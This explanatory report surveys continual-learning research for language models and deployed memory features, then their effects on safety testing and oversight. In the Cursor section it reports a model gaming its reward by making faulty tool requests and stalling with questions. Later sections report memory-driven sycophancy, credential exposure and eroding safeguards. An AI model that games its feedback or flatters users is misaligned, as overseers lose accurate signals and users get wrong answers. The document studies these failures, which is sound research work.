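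Related methods also show how the transfer can go wrong. Behrouz and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues (2026) on self-distillation for maths, in which a teacher model that has been given a lot of help stops expressing uncertainty. The student model learns to copy that confidence without having the help. In tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, performance on unfamiliar problems fell by as much as 40%. Other researchers have seen training collapse when they repeated self-distillation over many rounds, as a model learning during use would have to do.

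### Training data that the model writes

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning works much better when a model first writes out what follows from the training text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025), Zweiger and colleagues introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write these implications well. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of training material. SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set and tests it. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write material like the sets that improved the copy's test performance.

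Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test of learning facts from short passages. The models had to answer questions without seeing the passage again:

| Method | After 1 passage | After 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without generated text | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |

Self-written material clearly helped. But the 200 passages went into a single training run, so the right-hand column does not show what happens when a model is trained on passages one at a time. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of letting the model read the passage when it answers. Even a small model would probably do well that way, because the answers are in the passage.

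SEAL's other test does have an in-context baseline. The model sees a few examples of how a coloured grid changes and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. With only the examples in context, it solved none of the puzzles. Fine-tuning on synthetic variations of the examples raised the success rate to 10%, and SEAL raised it to 72.5%.

The apparent advantage of weight updates over context here is better evidence of the limits of a tiny model than of the limits of context. The model was Llama-3.2-1B, which has only about a billion weights, whereas GPT-6 Astra learned the much harder environments of ARC-AGI-3 with fixed weights. The puzzles were also a selected set, because the researchers followed common practice and removed those that remained unsolvable under standard settings. This left 11 for training and 8 for testing. With five attempts at each test puzzle, 72.5% is 29 successes out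 of 40.

SEAL does not solve forgetting either. Each edit is a round of fine-tuning, and nothing protects the earlier edits from it. Behrouz and colleagues cite Zweiger and colleagues on the risk that repeated edits cause catastrophic forgetting. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate edit needs its own training run. Scoring the candidates requires test questions, which an accountant who corrects one invoice doesn't supply.

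### Between context and weights

Some methods try to compress a long text into something smaller than a KV cache. They differ in what they change and in whether the change lasts after the session ends.

#### Context distillation and trained caches

Context distillation uses the same teacher and student as self-distillation, but the teacher's context holds the material to be learned, such as a manual or a record of past work. Behrouz and colleagues describe a version by Ye and colleagues (2026) that transfers old solutions and carefully tuned instructions into the weights. In a second project, Ye and colleagues extracted lessons from a deployed model's interactions, distilled them into its weights and repeated the cycle. This resembles the overnight stage Karpathy described.

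InfiniteICL, from three researchers in Hong Kong, has the model write questions and answers about each part of a long text, then keeps some of these and trains a small set of added weights on them. According to *The Memory Problem*, a newsletter article, the researchers claim this cut context length by 90% while matching or beating the results from the full text. On inputs of up to two million tokens, they claim better results than full context while keeping 0.4% of the input, or 8,000 tokens at the maximum length. The models of early 2025 often did badly with inputs that long, so full context is a weaker baseline there than it sounds. At the highest compression, InfiniteICL kept a little over 62% of full-context accuracy.

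Cartridges, by Eyuboglu and colleagues (2025), trains the cache and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A cartridge is a much shorter list of keys and values than the usual cache, trained until the model answers as if it had read the whole document. At the 328 kilobytes per token calculated earlier for Llama 3 70B, 100,000 tokens of invoices need about 33 gigabytes, while a trained cache of 2,000 entries would need about 0.7 gigabytes. The firm could delete a cartridge as easily as a file, but it would have to train again whenever the invoices changed.

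Behrouz and colleagues say Cartridges match the quality of in-context learning at a lower serving cost. But when they had a model learn two unfamiliar languages in turn, the model using Cartridges forgot at least one of them and did worse than plain in-context learning on at least one. A cache trained to replace one document may be poorly suited to learning several things in sequence.

#### Layers that train while the model reads

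In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights as it reads. It predicts the next token, measures the error and takes a small step of gradient descent, so those weights gradually encode the text. NVIDIA promoted this method as an alternative to full attention in January 2026. According to *The Memory Problem*, the time per token stays constant regardless of text length, and at two million tokens the method ran 35 times faster than full attention on an H100 chip.

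Google's Titans design also has a memory that changes during use, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, explain. It stores information according to how surprising the model finds it. A memory with a single weight m shows the principle. To store the value v under the key k, the model computes

new m = m + rate × (v − m·k) × k

The part in brackets is the error, or surprise. Suppose the key for a prepaid cost is 1, the value is 12 months and the rate is 0.5. Starting from zero, the first correction has an error of 12 and moves the memory to 6. A second identical correction moves it to 9 and a third to 10.5, with a smaller error each time. April's new rule then requires a small cost to be booked in one month. If that cost has the same key, the memory drops to 5.75, which is wrong under both rules.

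Real memories have far more weights, and different cases only partly share a key. But a memory of fixed size must eventually overwrite something, so with these methods catastrophic forgetting can happen within a session. They are mainly a way to handle long texts with less computation. The learning lasts beyond the session only if the software saves the changed weights for each user.

In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), the model goes over a text several times, refining its fast-changing weights on each pass, then clears the text from its cache and loses access to it. More passes made the model better at problems that required several steps of reasoning about the cleared text. The experiments used artificial tasks, a maths benchmark and models of modest size.

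#### Layers that change at different speeds

Nested Learning divides a model's memory into blocks that update at different rates. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's announcement of the method, says the aim is to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. A chain of three blocks, for example, might update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Each block adds up the corrections for its errors between updates, then applies them together. If the model processed invoices, the fastest block would adjust to today's invoices, while the slowest should change only in response to patterns that persist.

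Hope, the model built on this idea, did slightly better than its rivals in Google's tests of language and reasoning, which don't measure forgetting. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports average scores of about 58 for Hope, 57 for Titans and 52 for a standard transformer, with 1.3 billion weights each. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results do not resolve the problem.

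Hope's developers later pointed out that the blocks only postpone forgetting, because they store new knowledge in the same limited set of weights. The protection can also fail when blocks update at the same step, as all three would at step 10,000 in the example.

### Google's sleep framework

Google's approach stores new knowledge in separate weights. It reached a wide audience on 27 October 2026 through Google Research's *The sleep framework*, but the paper by Behrouz and colleagues dates from June, and an earlier version had been public since September 2025. During the awake phase, the model takes in new material and its fast blocks change. When a fast block is due for an update that might erase something the model has learned, the model stops taking input and enters the sleep phase.

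The first stage moves knowledge from the fast block to the next slower one:

1. The software calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It unlocks a small set of unused weights, called an expert, in the slower block. Everything else in the student stays frozen.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student has the fast block's new weights and the empty expert.
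4. The software trains only the expert, until the student's probabilities match the teacher's on text that the two have generated.
5. The student also practises continuing texts that the teacher wrote. It earns a reward for matching their meaning and wording, because Behrouz and colleagues found that a student could have the knowledge and still make little use of it.
6. The software applies the update and clears the fast block's own temporary experts, so that it can use the space again.

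If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slower one every 10,000, the fast block updates ten times for each update of the slower one. Each batch of knowledge gets a new expert, so the tenth batch does not overwrite the first.

In the second stage, which the paper calls dreaming, the model generates practice material about what it has recently learned. During generation, each layer also brings in one expert at random, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the samples that seem likely to teach the model most, along with a few random ones. As in SEAL, a copy of the model then trains on each remaining sample, and the sample receives a reward if the copy improves. On the grid puzzles, the model generated 60 samples per task and the software discarded 45 before training, which avoids much of the computation SEAL requires.

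The slowest block has no slower block to pass its experts to. The software reserves the spare weights in advance, so a model that kept learning for years would presumably run out of them. The experiments were too short to show what would happen then.

#### Results

The test closest to continual learning used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that the models had not been trained on. A model learned one after the other and then translated from each into English. Plain in-context learning lost most of its gains after the second language. With three stages of consolidation, the sleep model did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Fewer stages preserved less, which suggests that consolidation caused the improvement.

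The sleep model also did best at classifying messages and articles as new categories kept arriving. The methods it beat included elastic weight consolidation, an older method that limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Two of the three datasets were Banking-77 and Clinic-150, on which Bertsch and colleagues had found that a model with over a thousand examples in context did well. The sleep paper's in-context baseline was a small Llama model with 3 or 8 billion weights.

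For learning facts from passages, Behrouz and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | After 1 passage | After 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method, four speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Without random experts | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the sleep method's gain came from dreaming, the part adapted from SEAL. After 200 passages, the method scored 3 points higher than SEAL, a difference of about 29 of the 974 questions. On the grid puzzles, it succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of three successes in 40 attempts.

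The researchers also tested the consolidation stage on competition maths with Qwen3-8B, averaging 16 attempts per problem:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Self-distillation | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Sleep, without new weights | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
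| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |

The new weights, the framework's central idea, added about one point on each test. Each of these competitions has only a few dozen problems, so the gain could easily be noise. But the weights are meant to prevent forgetting, which these scores don't measure, so maths tests may not show their benefit.

The most striking claim is that the sleep model scored almost perfectly up to 10 million tokens on BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through very long texts. Titans' score fell sharply beyond one million tokens. GPT-4 failed much earlier, but it was tested without training on BABILong's practice problems, which the small models had received. Without that training, all the small models did much worse, including the sleep model. The result therefore shows that a model can learn which details to keep for a known kind of question. It does not cover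 cases such as an assistant reading a year of invoices, which has to retain details before it receives the questions.

For the same number of training steps, sleep took four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, but Behrouz and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to reach the same maths scores. They do not compare the computation for either method with that for writing a note, which takes one short reply from the model.

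None of these tests required the model to replace an old fact with a new one. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that a mistake is easy to correct before consolidation and hard to remove afterwards. It also notes that Google's post does not mention any plan to deploy the method and nobody outside the team has replicated the results.

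### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model changing its weights without training. Qwen3.5 27B inspected its own weights, wrote code to change them and tested the result. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, partly because fewer answers ran out of space, which sometimes happened because the model kept repeating itself. The gains did not accumulate, because every session began from the original weights, and the three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times' automated newsroom had found no independent replication by 26 November (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), another preprint from that month, each accepted edit does carry over to the next round.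 Neither experiment tests whether a model can learn a job from experience.

### How demanding the tests were

For weight updates to beat context and memory at a job, they would have to do so over a long series of lessons, with a strong model, against a good memory system. Four of the main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Largest model trained | Longest series of new material | Rival outside the weights |
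| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, sparse memory | 1.3 billion weights | 1,824 passages | None |
| Zweiger and colleagues, SEAL's puzzle test | 1 billion | One puzzle at a time | Examples in context |
| Behrouz and colleagues, sleep | 8 billion | Two languages, or up to 150 categories | Context, trained caches and simple retrieval |
| Fan and colleagues, self-editing | 27 billion | Eight sessions, each starting afresh | None |

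Only Lin and colleagues tested more than a thousand separate updates, using the second-smallest model in the table. All the models were much smaller than companies' flagship models, which could bias the results in either direction. A large model might have room for new knowledge without losing the old, but it is also much better at learning from context, so weight updates would have less to add.

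The biggest weakness of these experiments is their choice of baselines. Behrouz and colleagues did include retrieval with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on BABILong, and it held up better on long texts than GPT-4, but not as well as the sleep model. None of the experiments in the table compared weight updates with an agent that writes and revises its own lessons, as ACE or Claude Code does. The closest is the experiment in *Externalise the Memory*, where retrieval did better than training.

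Continual Learning Bench could provide a fairer comparison if someone entered a system that updates its weights, because the changing rules would test whether each system can revise what it has learned as well as retain it. Outside researchers can't retrain GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 between poker hands, so they would have to use an open model for both sides of the comparison, or OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run the test themselves.

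## Observations of deployed memory features and coding agents

While researchers tested weight updates on small models, the companies with the largest models gave their assistants memory in the form of text. By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini could remember information about a user from one conversation to the next, and coding agents could do the same for a software project. The companies document these features in detail but have published few measurements of how well they work.

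### What the assistants save

| Product | What it keeps | Who decides | When it is used | How to correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | A summary drawn from past chats, or an older-style list of saved memories | Mostly ChatGPT, but the user can ask it to remember something | When it seems likely to improve a reply | Tell ChatGPT, or edit the summary or list |
| Claude | Short files, one per topic | Mostly Claude, but the user can ask | In new conversations | Edit or delete the file, or tell Claude |
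| Gemini | Saved facts and instructions, and details from past chats | The user for saved facts, Gemini for the rest | When personalisation is on | Edit the saved fact, or delete the chat |
| Claude Code | A file of instructions and the model's own notes | The user writes the instructions, Claude the notes | At the start of each session | Edit the text |

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version in April 2024 took notes only during a conversation and usually needed a cue such as "remember". The notes also went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming that reads past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. The 2026 version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

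An automatic summary is less suitable for a rule that must always apply. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says that ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats and advises using saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained about the newer summary. One had been using saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer", roughly as an accountant would want to. The complaints are anecdotal, but a summary that the software keeps rewriting could lose a house rule the way compaction does. Users can go back to the explicit list of saved memories where OpenAI offers that option.

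Claude's older memory summarised a user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that in August 2026 this was replaced for most users with topic files that Claude updates during the conversation. A correction made in one chat could therefore reach a new chat without waiting for the daily summary. On paid plans, Claude can also use retrieval to search old chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists things that Claude never saves, even on request. They include financial account numbers, so a bookkeeper could not rely on this memory for a supplier's bank details.

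The new memory covers ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, but doesn't seem to extend to Claude Code. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that a journalist who asked about this was told the update focused on the other two products. A firm that uses Claude Code alongside either of them may have to give the same correction twice.

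Gemini's users can type facts into a settings page or ask Gemini in a chat to save them. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the example of a user who doesn't own a car. Gemini also learns from past chats through a setting that is on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Another feature, Personal Intelligence, draws on Gmail, Google Photos, search history and YouTube. It reached the voice mode, Gemini Live, in June 2026, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live just got more personal with a memory upgrade* (2026).

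The more sources an assistant uses, the harder it is to revise a fact. To stop Gemini from using a fact it found in a connected app, the user has to delete every chat that mentions the fact and disconnect the app. Google warns that if the user changes the original email or photo instead, Gemini's replies may not reflect the change for days.

### Whether any assistant changes its weights for one user

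The three companies' memory guides describe notes, summaries and searches, all of which supply text to a shared model. None describes changing a model's weights for an individual user. OpenAI's option to train on personal chats is separate and improves later models for everyone.

The guides do not explicitly rule out training separate weights for each user, but the controls they offer make much more sense for memories stored as text. Anthropic says that if a user corrects a company's old name in one file, every later conversation gets it right. That would be hard to promise if the name had been trained into a network. The documentation suggests that no major general-purpose assistant was updating its weights for individual users in late 2026.

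### The vendors' own measurements

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory by asking questions whose answers depend on something the user said earlier. For example, if a vegetarian asks for meal suggestions, the reply should contain no meat. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT recalled the relevant fact 41.5% of the time with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the 2026 system. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions where the right answer changes over time, its score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

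These are large gains on two of the five tests of substitution, lasting and being open to revision. But OpenAI designed both the evaluations and the product, and if the model answering the questions also changed between versions, some of the improvement may be due to the model. ChatGPT also still overlooks more than a quarter of its user's preferences, which is tolerable for restaurant tips but less so for a firm's accounts. Like other recall tests, these evaluations do not measure whether ChatGPT gets better at a task.

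Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that gives Claude a folder of files it can create, read, change and delete. The developer stores the files, and Anthropic says Claude checks the folder before starting a task. Anthropic launched the tool in September 2025 along with context editing, which deletes old tool results from the context window as it fills up.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test of both on complex search tasks. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and the two together improved it by 39%. If the baseline was 50 successes, that would mean about 64 with editing and 69 with both. The memory tool therefore added about 8% to what editing had already achieved:

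1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08

Most of the gain came from removing text, which fits the evidence that irrelevant passages distract models. In another test, a 100-turn web search, editing cut the number of tokens by 84%. Anthropic did not report a result for the memory tool alone or the number of tasks tested. The tool may also have helped mainly by preserving findings within one long search, which is different from learning between tasks.

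A third vendor figure bears more directly on the question. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic added its own version of dreaming to Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). On a schedule, the software reads an agent's past sessions and notes, looks for recurring mistakes and useful habits, and reorganises the notes. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or approve them first. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, which makes AI tools for legal work.

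If the completion rate is a share of tasks, a sixfold rise means the agents had been completing at most one task in six. Some of the lessons they saved were workarounds for problems with particular file types, and one such note could fix many tasks if they had all been failing for the same reason. That would still be a useful thing for an agent to learn on the job. But neither company has published the number of tasks, the length of the test, or the rates before and after, so the figure shows little about how much notes would help an agent that already does the job fairly well.

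### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Programming should be the easiest case for replacing continual learning with text because, as Amodei argued and Patel conceded, a codebase already records much of the work. Coding agents also have the most developed system for adding to that record. Many projects contain a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md in Claude Code.

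Anthropic advises users to add to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves retyping a correction from the last session. In effect, the user judges the outcome and extracts the lesson. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. A user can also attach a rule to a set of files, so it loads only when Claude opens one of them. The rule then doesn't depend on a search finding it, but someone has to know in advance where it applies. If Claude must never take a certain action, Anthropic suggests a hook, which is software that blocks the action even if Claude attempts it.

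*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several agents solved real programming problems with and without such a file. Files written by developers raised the success rate by about 4% on average, while files generated by a model lowered it by about 3%. Runs with a file also tended to cost more, often by around a fifth, because the agents generally followed the instructions and so read more files and ran more tests. Some of that work was unnecessary.

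The generated files seem to have failed mainly because they repeated things the agent could find for itself. They did help when the researchers removed the project's other documentation. This suggests that a note is worth including when it contains something missing from the code, such as the reason for Patel's odd-looking optimisation. Claude Code can draft its own instruction file by analysing the codebase, but on this evidence users would do better to cut much of that draft.

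Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*. On 124 code changes from ten projects, agents' median running time fell by about 29% when they had the file, and they wrote about 17% fewer tokens while completing a similar share of the work. The two studies used different projects and agents, which may explain their different findings on cost.

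Both tested a finished file rather than following one as it grew from corrections. Automated tests of code may also miss some of the benefit, because they can check whether the program works but not whether it follows the house style that a developer wrote the file to maintain.

### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known field experiment on AI and programming, from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When developers could use AI, most chose Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

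The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Patel raised this trial with Amodei.

The researchers suggest unwritten knowledge as one explanation for the slowdown. The developers knew what sort of data their code had to handle and which strange lines had to stay to keep older software working. The model lacked this information, and the developers found it hard to explain. The slowdown was also greater on tasks the developers already knew well. A model that had worked on the same project for five years might have done better, which is Patel's argument.

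But the researchers also suggest other possible causes, and better memory would not have fixed all of them. The projects were large and complicated, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they spent time checking and discarding code. They were also too optimistic about AI and may have used it where it didn't help.

METR started a larger study in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those may well be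 the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and it is redesigning the experiment.

The trials cannot show that memory files solved the problem of unwritten knowledge, because they compare working with AI to working without it. Between the two studies, the models improved, agents took over work previously done through editor suggestions, and developers gained practice. Any of these changes could have turned a slowdown into a speed-up. A stronger model might also infer from the code information that an earlier one needed to be given.

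To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to keep the model and the developers the same and randomly give the agent either its accumulated notes or an empty folder. This would repeat, in a workplace, the comparison that Continual Learning Bench makes between stateful and stateless systems. If the notes can replace continual learning, the difference in performance should grow over the months.

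### Cursor's retraining

Cursor instead regularly updates the weights of a model in use. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In the September post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor (2025) explains how it uses reinforcement learning to train the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

The post gives an example of a reward that teaches the model when to make a suggestion. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for making the suggestion is

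0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when it is less sure than that.

The method works best on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release new versions often. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect enough data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed almost the same, and the main benefit was that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

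Cursor can do this because programmers accept or reject its suggestions within seconds, as part of their ordinary work. The Tab model handled more than 400 million requests a day, or over 30 million in two hours. Any one decision is weak evidence, since a programmer may reject a good suggestion by accident, but such errors tend to average out over millions of decisions. The accountant's single correction provides far less data, and the consequences of a bookkeeping error may not appear until the end of the year.

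In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, and described the results in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor can release an improved version about every five hours. An agent's work doesn't produce a simple yes or no, so Cursor uses signals such as whether the agent's edits remain in the code and whether the user replies with a complaint. Cursor reported small effects, with edits remaining in the code about 2% more often and dissatisfied replies falling by about 3%.

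The model also learned to score well without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made a faulty request to a tool, so the agent learned to make faulty requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking more questions to put off risky edits. Both behaviors illustrate Greenblatt's warning that a model trained on feedback will exploit errors in that feedback. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward, but a small firm retraining its own bookkeeping assistant would be less likely to notice such problems.

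Cursor's results show that a company can keep updating a model's weights in a commercial product. But the model learns from all users together and has one set of weights for everyone, so it learns what programmers generally accept. A rule that one firm follows and a thousand others don't would have almost no effect on the model, or that firm's suggestions would get worse as the model learned from the majority. Cursor's users still have to write local rules in an instruction file.

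### Improvement over months

There appears to be no published study showing that an assistant gets better at its work over months with the same user or firm because of what it remembers. Harvey's figure comes closest, but it lacks the details needed to judge it.

In Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, *Learning curves*, people who had used Claude for at least six months had conversations that succeeded about 10% more often, as judged by Claude. Anthropic interprets this as people learning to use the assistant. Those who found it unhelpful may also have left before six months were up. Memory could have contributed too, but the comparison can't separate its effect from these other explanations.

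The lack of evidence doesn't mean the memory features fail. A study over many months is difficult when companies replace their models so often, because an assistant that does better work in June than in January may just be running on a newer model. The companies could avoid this problem by turning memory off for a random sample of tasks and comparing results with and without it within each month. Anthropic already lets users turn memory off for a single chat, but the chats they choose are not a random sample.

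## What memory and weight updates each mean for testing and oversight

Even if notes and weight updates taught the bookkeeping assistant its job equally well, the firm would have reason to care which one it used. Developers run most of their safety tests on a finished model before release, such as checking whether it refuses to write malware. Those results apply to the assistant in use only if it still behaves like the model the developer tested.

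### When the weights change after the test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the updates reward the assistant for satisfying users, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the results of the original refusal test no longer describe the model in use.

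This case is invented, but experiments have produced similar results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after they trained on material they had generated themselves. All of them became less safe, and the decline grew with each round of training. One agent had avoided phishing websites before the training but showed no such caution afterward. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the models lost the effects of safety training instead of a skill.

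Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk at Harvard and Stanford in February, argued that much of AI evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) would stop working for models that keep changing. Developers publish test results for a fixed model, and those results may not hold after an update. Repeating the tests after every update is too expensive. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would create 720,000 versions a day. A model might also adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results feed back into its training.

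Chan suggested some checks that take fewer resources. Classifiers can monitor a model while it is in use. Metamorphic tests check whether a model's answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For instance, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and night, even if the laws have changed since its release. A tester who doesn't know a firm's current bookkeeping rule could change the supplier's name on an invoice and see whether the bookkeeping assistant still books it the same way. But this test would miss an assistant that was consistently wrong. Chan said that nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they would probably not be enough.

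### Leaving continual learning out

In a New York Times interview with Ross Douthat published on 12 February 2026, Amodei suggested that developers could perhaps make AI systems safe "by not having them do continual learning". He said that fixed weights had made alignment easier because millions of copies meet different situations but are all the same agent. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. He thought a treaty that ruled out this one path might have some chance, though he was still very sceptical.

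This was a suggestion made in conversation, and Amodei told Patel the same month that Anthropic was working on continual learning. Developers would lose little from a ban if context and memory can do nearly everything that weight updates could. Otherwise, any company that ignored the ban would gain an advantage.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system isn't safer than one that keeps learning. The world changes, so a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. A system that kept learning could also adapt to new safety rules. This is a good argument against leaving a model fixed permanently, but a weaker one against the present practice, in which developers replace their models often and can test each one first. Between replacements, a firm can put new information, such as a new tax rule, in the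 context window.

Amodei's argument also assumes that an agent with fixed weights remains the same agent. That is doubtful once it has a memory.

### Whether memory leaves the tested model unchanged

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes memory and retrieval from its warning because they don't change the weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) include both, along with learning inside a single conversation. They argue that testers should follow how a system's behaviour changes with experience, wherever it stores that experience.

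A model's safety behaviour can weaken during a long conversation even though its weights stay the same. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that in long conversations "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its safeguards. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

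#### Ordinary notes

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether harmless notes can make an agent less safe without any attacker. They could not simply count violations over time, because the work may change too. When they ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, which was approaching collapse, violations rose both with and without memory. They therefore used a more controlled method:

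1. They replayed the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and took a snapshot of the agent's memory at each stage.
2. At each stage, they gave the agent the same 40 requests and didn't let it store anything from them.
3. They repeated each request without any memory.
4. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to the memory.

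In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, violations usually increased as memory accumulated. The rate reached about 30% to 50% with memory systems that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with one that favoured recent material. These rates come from a stress test, for which the researchers picked requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. Violations also rose with randomly chosen requests, but the rates were lower.

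Some violations came from summaries. In one example, the agent had processed emails offering one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The summary gave £15,000 to £25,000 as the range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000, although no one had promised that amount in any email.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents with access to a computer's files. The agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the routine notes about software work in their memory grew, up to 20,000 tokens. This happened in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two of 20 tests) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on another. None of the agents pointed out the problem.

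Remembering personal preferences can also have side effects. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's impatience, thrift or willingness to take risks, then had them use software tools on tasks where these traits were irrelevant. Across eight models, tool settings got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this fault, so it is probably less common in ordinary use. But a note that the accountant hates waiting might lead the bookkeeping assistant to check fewer old invoices, and she might never realise that the note was the cause.

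#### Flattery

Memory can also increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation:

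| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

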